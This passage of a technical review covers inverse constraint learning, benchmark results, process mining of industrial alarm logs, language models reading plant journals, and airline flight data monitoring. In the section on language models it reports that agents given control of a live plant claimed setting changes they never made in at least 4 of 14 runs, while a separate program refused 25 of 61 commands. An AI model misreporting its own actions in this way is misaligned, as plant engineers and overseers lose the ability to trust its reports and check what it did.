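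## Proofs and benchmark tests of what the methods recover

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that under ideal conditions inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube. This tube contains the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, along with every state from which failure has become unavoidable. The method does not, in general, recover the failure set itself, even when the demonstrations are perfectly safe and the operators' objectives are known exactly. For a driver among trees, the failure set contains the positions where the car touches a tree, while the tube also includes a car travelling at high speed two metres from a trunk.

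### Why safe demonstrations cannot separate the two sets

The proof rests on a lemma: an expert who avoids only the failure set and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same best behaviour. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The tube contains the failure set, so anyone who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set.
2. Every path that starts inside the tube ends in failure, so anyone who never fails has never entered the tube.
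3. The same policies therefore satisfy both rules, and whichever policy earns the most under one rule also earns the most under the other.

The theorem then compares the expert with a learner that has no constraint yet. Both choose with some randomness, so the learner visits every state now and then, and the expert visits every state outside the tube. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit state $s$, the function that best tells them apart is

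$$c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

Where the learner goes four times as often as the expert, $c$ is about 1.4. Where the expert never goes, the denominator is zero and $c$ is infinite. The expert avoids only the tube, so $c$ is infinite at every state in the tube and finite everywhere else.

No real crew visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues relax the requirement to visit them all by pooling demonstrations of several tasks, but the pool still has to cover the safe states, and any it misses are added to the forbidden set. They also define the tube for the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind. In ordinary weather, a driver could enter a state that a gust would make fatal, meet no gust and drive out again. Step 2 then fails, and the record of that run would count as evidence that the state is safe.

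The experiments used a simulated car and a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version of the car could change its speed by up to 1.5 units and a sluggish version by up to 0.7, while a disturbance could push either by up to 0.6 in each direction. Programs that knew the obstacle's location generated about 200 demonstrations for each version, with varied starts and goals. The researchers ran the multi-task game from the previous section and compared the learned regions with tubes they had calculated directly. The learned regions resembled the tubes, and the sluggish car's region was larger than the agile car's. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to states the demonstrations missed.

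Earlier experiments had mostly used agile robots. A robot that can stop almost instantly has a tube barely larger than its failure set, so the algorithms appeared to be recovering the failure set.

### A braking example

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, and its brakes reduce its speed by $b$ metres per second every second. Leaving out reaction time, it needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. A collision is unavoidable once the gap $g$ satisfies

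$$g < \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The obstacle stays where it is, but the keep-out distance depends on the speed and the brakes:

| Speed | Car, $b = 8$ m/s² | Lorry, $b = 4$ m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

If a driver always brakes a car as late as possible, an ideal algorithm would infer a keep-out distance of 25 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s. A lorry that started braking at that distance and speed would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. A rule mined from the lorry would make the car keep 50 metres away when 25 is enough.

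What a method recovers also depends on which variables are recorded. If the record contains the gap but not the speed, and the driver sometimes parks beside the obstacle, the demonstrations include gaps close to zero. A method that never forbids a demonstrated state would find no keep-out distance.

The 80 percent limit for the tank in the first section also depends on the equipment. With a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, the limit would be 60 percent. With the original pump and a valve that takes two minutes to act instead of ten, it would be 96 percent.

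Qadri and colleagues work through such transfers for a program that plans afresh for the new system. A constraint from a system that can stop instantly does no harm on one that stops more slowly, because the program calculates the stopping distance itself. A constraint from a sluggish system makes an agile one too cautious. A constraint from a moderately agile system can also make a sluggish one too cautious, because the program adds its own margin to the one already in the constraint.

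Making a new plan for the lorry prevents the accident, because a program that planned the lorry's route around the car's 25-metre rule would start braking at 50 metres. Copying an alarm threshold from one plant to another involves no such planning.

As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the car and the lorry, this leaves the car's keep-out set, because it lies inside the lorry's. Another vehicle would help only if it could stop faster than the car. Results on inferring rewards are more encouraging. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent studies showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove the ambiguity about what the expert wants. The paper itself develops algorithms for choosing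 which dynamics to observe, but a plant crew normally has only one set of equipment to demonstrate on.

### Many constraints fit the same safe runs

If the safe runs on a seven-by-seven grid visit 15 of its 49 squares, any combination of the other 34 could be forbidden, which leaves more than 17 billion possible rules. Knowing the goal eliminates only some of them.

Algorithms classify the remaining squares by default rules, which are not evidence of whether those squares are dangerous. Some algorithms forbid everything the expert did not do, and others permit anything the expert had no incentive to do (see the previous section).

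Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested four algorithms on grids of this size, with four different arrangements of forbidden squares. Three of the four learned to behave much like the expert, but the recovered constraints differed markedly from the true ones and were usually too large, even with the two algorithms that penalise large forbidden sets. Closely matching the crew's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a recovered rule is correct.

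The multi-task game shows exactly how a wrong reward, like the one that left out the long walk to the hand valve, passes into the constraint. A policy's score in the game is $r - \lambda c$, the reward minus the weighted constraint. If the observer mistakenly uses $r + e$ for the reward, a learned constraint $c'$ with weight $\lambda'$ explains the same behaviour equally well when

$$\lambda' c' = \lambda c + e.$$

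Suppose the observer overrates fast pumping by 3 units because the log omits wear on the pump. The learned constraint then penalises fast pumping by 3 units even if it is safe. More runs of the same task would confirm the penalty.

Kim and colleagues showed that varied tasks help with the unvisited squares, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside one. When the algorithm learned from a single task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the maze.

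They also proved how many tasks are enough for the learned constraint to work on new tasks from the same source. The number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The guarantee covers average performance on similar tasks, so it does not extend to a plant upset unlike anything in the records.

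### The benchmark and its planted limits

Because nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers observe, Liu and colleagues built constraints into simulations and trained programs to earn as much reward as possible without breaking them. The researchers used the programs' runs as demonstrations, excluding any that broke a constraint. They do not state how many demonstrations the algorithms received.

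A benchmark like this can test whether an algorithm finds a limit that definitely exists, but not whether real operators follow limits of that form or want what the assumed reward describes, because the demonstrator pursued exactly that reward. The researchers also chose only thresholds that a program would cross if it didn't know about them, and these are the easiest kind to infer.

Five of the tasks involve simulated machines. Three walking robots must not cross a line behind them, although moving backwards is easier and earns more reward. A swimming robot must not cross a line in front of it. A cart balancing a pole earns up to ten times as much reward on the left but must not go too far left.

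The two highway tasks use the HighD dataset, drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, which the researchers split into 3,041 scenarios. A program drives one car while the others follow their recorded paths. The car must stay at or below 40 m/s in one task and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. The surrounding traffic is real, but the demonstrations of these limits come from a trained program rather than a recorded driver.

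Liu and colleagues compared four methods. GACL reduces the reward for behaviour that looks unlike the expert's. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert from the learner. MECL is the neural-network version of maximum likelihood, and VICRL learns a probability distribution over constraints to represent uncertainty about them. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the limit, followed by the average reward collected before any violation.

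| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
| Cart and pole | 100%; 0.9 | 58%; 5.7 | 73%; 1.0 | 39%; 6.6 |
| Highway speed | 14%; −19.3 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
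| Highway distance | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

No method did best on every test. GACL broke the highway limits least often, but its car left the road far more often than the other methods' cars, so its low violation rates do not mean that it drove safely. The other three methods' highway rewards vary by more than 10 points either way, so the differences between them are meaningless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a program can break a limit even when the learned constraint is correct, so a violation rate also mixes two kinds of error.

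The 20-metre limit is a poor safety rule. The average speed in the recordings is about 30 m/s, so a 20-metre gap lasts two thirds of a second, while the usual two-second recommendation would require 60 metres. The researchers tried limits of 40 and 60 metres, but a program that knew the limit kept driving off the road to maintain the gap. They also rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, partly because many of the recorded cars were already going faster at the start of a scenario. An algorithm that recovers the 20-metre limit has therefore recovered a value chosen to work in the simulator. Because the limit is the same at every speed, the task also doesn't test whether an algorithm can learn the relationship between speed and distance in the braking example.

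The researchers also added random actions to the demonstrations until 20, 50 or 80 percent of the runs contained a violation. Policies learned from these demonstrations broke the limits more often, especially with GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply at 80 percent.

A later method lets the user set the required level of confidence that the inferred constraint is strict enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, with this level set at 70 percent, the method produced fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on the same highway tasks.

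### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yang and Sibai tested their learned safety filter on four simulated systems, using demonstrations from controllers that knew the true limits. They compared it with a baseline filter of the same kind trained with correct safety labels.

| System | Demonstrations | Collisions: learned labels | Collisions: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 150 | 0% | 0% |
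| Inverted pendulum | Not stated | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car at a fixed speed | 100 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 60 | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The quadrotor reached its goal in 77 percent of runs, compared with 98 percent using correct labels. A slower version of the training reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3 percent. With ROCBF, an older method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, the quadrotor crashed in 75 percent of runs and never reached its goal. The simplest robot had no collisions with ROCBF but reached its goal less than 10 percent of the time.

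Benchmarks often give the algorithm a hint about which measurements matter. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order and timing of events and tests them in newly generated environments, which is harder than reusing the training environment, but every method it compared received the features related to the true constraint. Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit and a position limit in single-task tests by letting the constraint depend only on speed or only on position. When they added noise to the expert's actions, they no longer recovered the exact limits, though the resulting policies earned more reward than the expert and were just as safe. An engineer with 8,000 historian signals would first have to guess which ones belong in the rule.

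A rule is much easier to recover when its form is already known. Zhang and colleagues gave their algorithm the form of the rule and one expert run per task, so it had to estimate only the missing number. It recovered a quadcopter limit of 64 exactly and returned −2.98 for a half-cheetah limit of −3. For the ant, whose position also had to stay above −3, it returned −2.05, which forbids some safe ground. The earlier method ICSDICE was off by almost the same amount in the other direction, returning −3.99, which would let the robot into unsafe ground.

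They then tested four mazes without specifying the form of the rule. They computed the score by dividing the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method adapted for the test. The test was easier than mining a rule from a plant in two ways. The researchers marked the most suspicious 15 percent of each map as forbidden for every method, so no method could lose points by forbidding half the maze. They also scored the maps at zero speed, where the stopping distance is zero and the backward reachable tube is no larger than the obstacle.

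A planner steering through the mazes with the learned maps spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 percent with maps from ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6 percent there because it cut corners. IQ-Learn, which imitates the expert without learning a map, spent 0.1 percent of its time in forbidden areas in one maze but reached the goal from 5 of 20 starting points.

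In the larger robot tasks, a simulated ant trained with the new method broke its hidden position limit in 15 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 82 with ICSDICE, and earned slightly more reward. A one-legged hopping robot broke its limit in 18 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 111 with ICSDICE. These are averages over ten training runs.

The tests by Papadopoulos and Vouros are unusual because people, not programs, supplied the demonstrations. SafeQIL and VICRL learned from the same demonstrations. A third program, SAC, optimized the reward without accounting for safety. The table lists the average safety cost per run, which increases with violations, and then the reward.

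| Task | People | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 0; 11.4 | 49.2; 27.5 | 63.0; 21.9 | 34.2; 5.3 |
| Circle within a boundary | 0; 24.3 | 392.2; 58.8 | 5.5; 26.3 | 29.3; 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0; 14.1 | 299.3; 19.5 | 34.7; −14.1 | 70.1; −3.8 |
| Push an object | 0; 7.5 | 245.4; 1.5 | 55.8; −9.1 | 57.2; −0.6 |

VICRL came close to the human standard only in the circling task, where the limit is a simple boundary. In the first task it was no safer than the program that ignored safety, and in the last two it had lower safety costs but failed to do the job. SafeQIL was more consistent, but it also earned negative rewards in the last two tasks, and its safety cost in the button-pressing task varied by 73 points either way between training runs.

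The pushing task also violates an assumption behind many of these methods, that a learner free of the constraint will outperform the expert and its extra reward will show what the expert gave up. People earned five times as much reward as SAC while staying within every limit. SAC was worse at pushing, so comparing its reward with theirs reveals little about which shortcuts they had refused.

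## Alarm and event logs from process plants

Unlike the benchmarks in the previous section, a plant's log has no planted limit and no known reward. Studies of these logs therefore mostly use process mining rather than inverse constraint learning. Process mining reconstructs the usual order of steps in a task from event logs, so it can show what operators usually do when an alarm sounds. It is hard to derive safety rules from these usual responses, because safety rules concern what operators must never do.

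### From raw log to workflow

The University of Alberta group published its method in the most detail. In *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues analysed a year-long log from an industrial pipeline. Li analysed the same log.

When studying one alarm at a time, Li first cuts the log into episodes. An episode starts when the alarm sounds and ends when the same alarm returns to normal. If the alarm repeats before it clears, Li keeps only the part after the last repetition. Li then deletes every event whose tag differs from the alarm's. This removes unrelated events, but if an operator clears a level alarm by adjusting a pump, it also removes that adjustment, because the pump has its own tag.

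Hu and colleagues wanted to link several alarms, so they skipped the cutting and treated the whole log as one long sequence. Both versions use the heuristics miner, an algorithm that scores each pair of events by how consistently one follows the other. Let $|A>B|$ be the number of times event $B$ comes directly after event $A$. The direct dependency of $B$ on $A$ is

$$A \rightarrow B = \frac{|A>B| - |B>A|}{|A>B| + |B>A| + 1}.$$

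It approaches 1 if $B$ often follows $A$ and the reverse never happens. If both orders are equally common, it is zero. The 1 in the denominator holds down pairs with little evidence, so a pair seen once scores only 0.5. For an event that repeats itself, such as an alarm that keeps sounding, the score is

$$A \rightarrow A = \frac{|A>A|}{|A>A| + 1}.$$

Two other scores use the first formula with different counts. The length-two dependency counts $ABA$ sequences against $BAB$ sequences, which detects an operator going back and forth between two settings. The long-distance dependency counts $B$ anywhere after $A$ within a set window.

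When $B$ and $C$ both follow $A$, the miner also has to decide whether they are two steps of one response or two alternatives. Hu and colleagues use

$$A \rightarrow B \wedge C = \frac{\big|\,|B>C| - |C>B|\,\big|}{|A>B| + |A>C|}.$$

A weakness of this formula is that it gives two steps the same score, zero, whether crews never combine them or take them together equally often in either order.

The workflow then takes shape as follows:

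1. Discard events that occur too rarely.
2. Calculate the direct, length-two and long-distance scores for every remaining pair, and enter each set in a matrix with one row and one column per event.
3. Remove negative scores.
4. Find the highest score in each row and column. If it reaches a threshold, keep it, along with any others almost as high.
5. Draw the surviving links as arrows between events.

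Hu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9. A pair that occurs $n$ times, always in the same order, scores $n/(n+1)$, so it needs at least nine occurrences to pass. The miner would therefore discard an emergency response that a crew had carried out perfectly eight times.

### Five alarms mined by hand

Suppose the tank from the first section has a high-level alarm at 70 percent, and the log contains five episodes.

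| Episode | Events in the log | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm, open outlet valve, clear | |
| 2 | Alarm, open outlet valve, clear | |
| 3 | Alarm, open outlet valve, slow pump, clear | |
| 4 | Alarm, raise alarm limit, clear | |
| 5 | Alarm, clear | The operator radios the upstream unit, which cuts the feed |

Episode 5 contains no operator action, so Li's procedure deletes it. In the other four, opening the valve directly follows the alarm three times and the reverse never happens, so the score is 3/4. The direct dependency matrix, with negative scores set to zero, is:

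| First event | Open valve | Slow pump | Raise limit | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Open valve | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Slow pump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Raise limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

No link reaches 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, two links survive and give the workflow "alarm, open valve, clear".

That is sensible advice for a new operator, but it doesn't specify the level at which the tank is in danger. The miner dropped the raised limit only because it happened once. If three operators had raised the limit and one had opened the valve, it would have produced "alarm, raise limit, clear". The radio call may have been the best of the five responses, since it dealt with the cause, but the matrix has no place for it.

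### What the pipeline log contained

The real log contained 13,917 events of 134 kinds. Li's one-alarm version divided it into 2,883 episodes and used fewer than half of the events. Li obtained four or five useful sets of relationships from seven process models, and attributes this to the tag-matching rule and to a mining algorithm that discards less frequent behaviour.

Raising the alarm limit, which the first section described as a tempting shortcut, appears in these data. In a sample from the segmented log, three increasingly serious high alarms sounded on one tag between 06:55 and 06:58. At 07:34 an operator changed the alarm limit, and all three cleared in the same second. The next alarm on that tag ended the same way after 11 minutes. Li's model accordingly links limit changes to the clearing of both high and low alarms on the tag. The operators may have had a good reason, such as a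 limit that no longer suited the way the pipeline was running, but the log has no field for recording it.

Hu and colleagues present four workflows from their many-alarm version. In the first, operators cleared a low alarm by opening a valve, and cleared the two more serious alarms on the same variable by changing the alarm limits. In the second, a command to close a valve set off the alarm, two pumps stopped, and an operator reopened the valve. The third contains three alarms that came and went without operator action. The fourth is more complex, with six alarm variables and ten responses, some of them adjustments to a pump's controller.

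The researchers suggest using such workflows to train operators and to guide them during upsets. They leave to later work the two problems that matter most for a safety rule: how to check a workflow against the alarm response manual, and how to tell which of several responses is best.

### Other plants, other time windows

Deciding which actions count as a response to an alarm is harder than the five tidy episodes suggest. In *Towards Operator 4.0, Increasing Production Efficiency and Reducing Operator Workload*, Dörgő, Varga and colleagues (2018) studied about four months of records from a delayed coker (a unit that breaks down heavy oil residue) at MOL's Danube Refinery in Hungary. On the advice of process engineers, they searched for related alarms within 60 seconds before or after the operators' actions. They counted actions within ten seconds of each other as one intervention.

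This gave more than 5,000 episodes. The researchers followed up one frequent pair of actions and found nine links between operator actions, but only two between actions and alarms. In some of the longer patterns, operators pressed the same key several times to step a setting up or down.

The same group later studied a refinery unit that uses hydrofluoric acid, where mistakes could be far more dangerous. In *Simultaneous Process Mining of Process Events and Operator Actions for Alarm Management*, Bántay, Dörgö and colleagues (2022) work mainly on the log itself, converting raw records into a format that holds the start and end of each alarm and the actions it triggered. They conclude that process mining needs a log designed for the purpose. In *Cyclic mining of alarm and operator action events for enhanced process operation*, Rahaman, Alinezhad and colleagues (2024) mine both alarms and operator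 actions to study how faults spread from one variable to another.

At ABB, Schmidt and colleagues started from operator interventions instead of alarms. Their tool groups actions that are close together in time, then looks for a likely cause by comparing sensor readings just before the group with their normal averages. It builds workflows from similar groups, such as one for handling the burner of a waste incinerator. Users can filter out rarely executed steps to leave a short guide, which the system would offer to operators when the situation recurs. An expert checks the guide first, which is necessary because the filter can also remove precautions that apply only in unusual conditions.

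### Predictable responses at a Rotterdam refinery

The most thorough check on mined responses is in *Identifying procedural automation opportunities in the process industry using pattern mining* (van der Hoorn, 2023). Van der Hoorn looked for responses that Shell could automate at its Rotterdam site. The log covered two refinery units for just over three years and contained 2,266 different alarms and 28,646 different operator actions.

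To find the actions relevant to an alarm, the program first used the plant's flow diagrams to keep only tags on the same or a connected diagram. For one fan alarm, this reduced 13,139 tags to 383. The program then used a statistical test to compare the share of each action that fell in the periods after the alarm with the share expected by chance. If those periods covered 2 percent of the record, about 2 percent of unrelated actions should fall in them. For the fan's own controller, the share was 39 percent. The periods ran for up to 12 hours after the alarm cleared, whereas Dörgő and colleagues used 60 seconds. In one episode, about eight hours passed before an operator returned the fan to automatic control.

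Plant documents and operators supplied the correct responses to 20 alarms. Ten of these alarms were used to tune the program, which found the correct response to each. For the other ten, the most common mined pattern matched the correct response to eight alarms and had one extra action for the ninth. For the tenth, the most common pattern was muting the alarm.

Even where the match succeeded, the exact reference sequence accounted for only 10 to 30 percent of the episodes, not counting longer sequences that contained it. The test also covers only responses that somebody at the plant could already state, so it can't measure how well the program finds responses that nobody there can put into words.

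The program then ranked the 400 most frequent alarms by how predictable the response was, how often the alarm occurred and how urgent it was. Staff reviewed the top ten and considered two worth automating. Of the other eight, three already belonged to automated procedures, three concerned distillation columns that staff thought needed a different kind of control, and two had consequences too mild to justify the work.

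Several of these responses differed from the documents. For a pressure alarm on a compressor, the documents prescribe one of three controllers, but operators nearly always used a fourth. The most predictable response in the top ten was to a high-level alarm that operators set off deliberately. They overfilled an oil vessel because a later procedure needed the extra oil. An algorithm that treated this vessel's records as safe demonstrations would set the safe limit above the alarm level, even if overfilling is unsafe.

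The fan alarm came closest to revealing an unwritten limit. It sounds when the fan vibrates too much, and the documents advise reducing the speed. Operators often did, but in another common pattern they increased it. Staff explained that both work, because the fan resonates at a particular load and the operator only has to move it away from there. Two opposite actions therefore serve one rule. With $s$ for the load, $s_r$ for the load at which the fan resonates, $\delta$ for a margin and $d$ for a permitted time, an engineer could write it as

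$$G_{[0,T]}\big(|s - s_r| \leq \delta \rightarrow F_{[0,d]}(|s - s_r| > \delta)\big).$$

Whenever the load comes too close to resonance, it must move away within time $d$. Nobody estimated the three numbers. Without the staff's explanation, a reader of the log would have seen only two contradictory habits.

### Startups and shutdowns against the written procedure

Plants usually have written procedures for startups and shutdowns. In conformance checking, software or an engineer compares the procedure with the workflow mined from the log to find differences. Dasani, Shah and colleagues did this in *Monitoring Safety of Process Operations Using Industrial Workflows* for one startup of a gas-fired boiler at the University of Alberta's heating plant, on 9 November 2012.

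The procedure has 18 steps and fills 21 pages. The researchers focused on the part where operators light the burners in turn, so that thick metal components warm slowly and evenly. The written order is burner 1 for 20 minutes, then 2, then 3, then 1 again, and operators must light each burner before shutting off the previous one. The control system stored 735 alarms and events during the three-hour startup. In the workflow mined from these records, the order was 1, 4, 3, 2.

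The shift supervisor's log and conversations with the crew showed that the boiler had started from hot standby. In that case, operators may light any two of the bottom burners without rotating them. The crew appeared to have broken the written procedure because it didn't mention this exception, which the researchers recommended adding.

According to the supervisor's log, burner 4 had never been lit. Its flame scanner was too sensitive and had picked up the flame of burner 1 below it. This explains the false status signal, but not why the operator's settings also showed burner 4 switched on. The control system had also recorded burner 1 under burner 5's tag. If a program had learned the startup sequence from the event log alone, its instructions would have wrongly included lighting burner 4.

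The hot-standby exception is a piece of unwritten operating knowledge. The log showed a gap between practice and procedure, which people then explained. A conformance check flags dangerous departures from procedure, such as the Texas City startups, in the same way as harmless ones.

### Judging a response by whether the alarm returns

*A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response* (Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure of success calculated from the log to separate good responses from bad ones. It labels an operator's acknowledgement of an alarm a failure if the same instrument raises another alarm within 30 minutes, a period taken from a guideline on how long operators need to act.

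Their data were 26,473 alarm records from an ammonia plant, most of them from around a power cut that forced an emergency shutdown. Only 119 events met the definition of failure. The researchers trained a model on two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest, which included 41 failures. The model was right 99.5 percent of the time, the same as a program that always predicted success would have been, and it found only 2 of the 41 failures.

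When the researchers lowered the model's warning threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.012, the model found 90 percent of the failures, and about a third of its warnings were correct. They chose the new threshold after seeing the test results, so the model would probably perform worse on new data.

The label has some relation to safety. It counts a low alarm that turns into a very low one within half an hour as a failure, and an operator would want to know about that in advance. But it measures only whether the same instrument alarms again. An operator who raises the tank's alarm limit from 70 to 90 percent while the level hovers at 85 counts as a success. So does one who pushes the problem into the next vessel, because the new alarm comes from a different instrument, and so does a crew whose gauge is stuck. A careful operator who lets a level drain slowly may count as a failure, because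 the reading crosses the limit a few times on the way down. The label also isn't tied to any particular action, since acknowledging an alarm only confirms that someone has seen it.

### Language models and the plant journal

Language models can read journals, which contain some of the reasons missing from event logs. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested whether models use this information. Joo and Kim gave four language models the records of past incidents at a Korean test facility that produces very dry air, and asked them to diagnose what had gone wrong. The models worked as agents, choosing which data to look up.

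For each of four incidents, the researchers made the lesson available to the agents in one of three ways: they wrote it into the text about the plant that every agent reads, put the journal entry directly in the prompt, or left the entry in the journal, where agents could search for it. The table gives the average score, which is the share of required points that the diagnosis included. Bonus points can raise the score above 1.

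| Incident | Lesson in the plant text | Entry in the prompt | Entry only in the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drying unit oscillates | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.642 |
| Chain of stops at low airflow | 1.019 | 1.023 | 0.856 |
| Drying unit repeatedly stops itself | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.291 |
| Settings changed from outside | 0.480 | 0.550 | 0.396 |

The agents did worst with the journal in every case, mainly because they rarely searched it. In the main evaluation, they used the search tool in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. Putting the whole journal in the prompt is impractical, since the plant's journal and documents total about 1.5 million characters and the researchers had picked out the relevant entry beforehand. The researchers recommend adding each lesson to the plant text soon after an incident.

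People had investigated these incidents and written down what they learned, so the study is about delivering explicit knowledge. The study also gives a reason not to let agents keep the journal. When Joo and Kim let agents change settings on the live plant, the agents reported changes they had not made in at least 4 of 14 runs. In one run, an agent reported five changes during a period of over three hours in which it issued no commands. A separate safety program checked every command against limits that engineers had set, and refused 25 of 61.

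Engineers at GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, went further and built a system in which the model does not trace causes. Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe the system, which is in use at two gas power plants, in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*. When a turbine shuts itself down, an engineer has to work backwards through the control logic to find what could have caused the shutdown. This can take hours, and a wrong answer could misdirect the investigation.

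In an earlier prototype, a language model planned this search. When asked 40 questions three times each, it retrieved different evidence between runs and occasionally answered without retrieving any. The replacement uses fixed software to trace the logic, while the model helps classify the question and puts the retrieved evidence into words. Another language model graded the answers, giving the new system 94 percent and the old one 85 percent.

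Even a perfect trace gives only the possible causes, so engineers need the measurements from the time to find out which one occurred. Fu and Gabriel replayed an October 2025 shutdown involving a compressor valve. Under the logic, a mismatch between the valve's commanded and actual position could trigger the shutdown, and the stored data showed the command falling from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. Engineers had written all of this logic, so here too the system retrieves rules that already exist.

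### How many of the results are safety rules

| Study | Records | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Pipeline, one year | Four workflows | Left to later work |
| Dörgő and colleagues | Coker, four months | Eleven links around one pair of actions | Engineers chose the time windows |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Power plant, six months | Step-by-step guides | An expert, before use |
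| van der Hoorn | Two refinery units, three years | 400 alarms ranked, two responses chosen | Staff reviewed the top ten |
| Dasani and colleagues | One boiler startup, three hours | Four findings | The shift crew |
| Tamascelli and colleagues | Ammonia plant, July to November 2017 | Chance that an alarm returns | The 30-minute label |

None of these studies produced a safety specification. Almost everything they found is a routine response, such as opening a valve, slowing a fan or changing a limit. The fan's resonance could become a specification with more work, though it would mainly protect the fan. The hot-standby exception is a useful permission, but it doesn't define what must never happen. In both cases, the people who run the equipment provided the interpretation.

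Better process mining algorithms might not find many more prohibitions, because they reconstruct workflows from what operators do, and a prohibition shows up as an action operators avoid. The methods in the second section infer prohibitions from what the operator would have gained by acting differently, which process mining does not model.

Besides conversation, Hu and colleagues list scheduling tasks, checking manuals and thinking about causes among the things the log can't record. For a planned boiler shutdown at the same heating plant, Dasani (2013), in *Developing Industrial Workflows from Process Data*, had to look to phone conversations and the supervisor's log sheet for what the control room data lacked. If a field operator turns a valve by hand, the log records at most a change in a downstream reading.

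Decisions not to act are the hardest to recover from these logs. An experienced operator may acknowledge an alarm and leave the valve alone, knowing that opening it would upset the next unit, while a distracted operator may acknowledge the same alarm and forget about it. If the alarm then clears, both episodes look the same in the log, and Li's procedure deletes them because they contain no response.

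## Flight data from routine airline operations

Airlines have written rules about when a crew must abandon a landing, so analysts can use flight recordings to compare those rules with what pilots actually do. Plant logs rarely allow this comparison.

### How flight data monitoring works

After a flight, the airline copies the recording to a computer on the ground, where software checks it against preset limits. A breach of a limit is called an exceedance. For example, each type of airliner has a maximum speed for flying with its flaps extended (flaps are wing surfaces that add lift at low speed). With $f$ for "flaps extended", $v$ for speed and $v_F$ for the maximum, the check is

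$$G_{[0,T]}(f \rightarrow v \leq v_F).$$

Engineers set this limit when they designed the aircraft, so it is an explicit rule.

Someone also has to decide which breaches to report. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that many monitoring programmes report a poor approach to the runway only if it breaks more than one criterion. Some raise only a low-level alert until it breaks three. Most airlines, however, tell their pilots to abandon the landing if the approach breaks any one criterion.

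Preset limits catch only the problems that someone anticipated. Anomaly detection looks for flights that differ from the rest. Software turns each approach into a list of numbers, such as the speed, height, thrust and rate of descent at fixed distances from the runway, and measures how far each list lies from those of similar flights. For one measurement, the distance could be

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

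where $x$ is the flight's value, $\mu$ the fleet's average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If aircraft pass 500 feet at 5 knots above their reference speed on average, with a standard deviation of 5, an aircraft at 25 knots above has a $z$ of 4.

Combinations of measurements can reveal more than single measurements. An aircraft that is slow with its engines at idle is still losing speed, yet each value alone could be within its limit. Pilots often set the engines to idle when the aircraft is too fast, and a speed slightly below target may be harmless at normal thrust.

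Algorithms that flag unusual flights can flag safe ones, such as a flight that looks odd because of an air traffic instruction, so someone who knows the operation has to judge the results. They can also miss a dangerous habit that the whole fleet shares, because it looks normal. Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management*, say such algorithms can reveal changes in pilots' control handling that rule-based checks might miss, but they list false alarms and validation among the unsolved problems.

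### Unstable approaches

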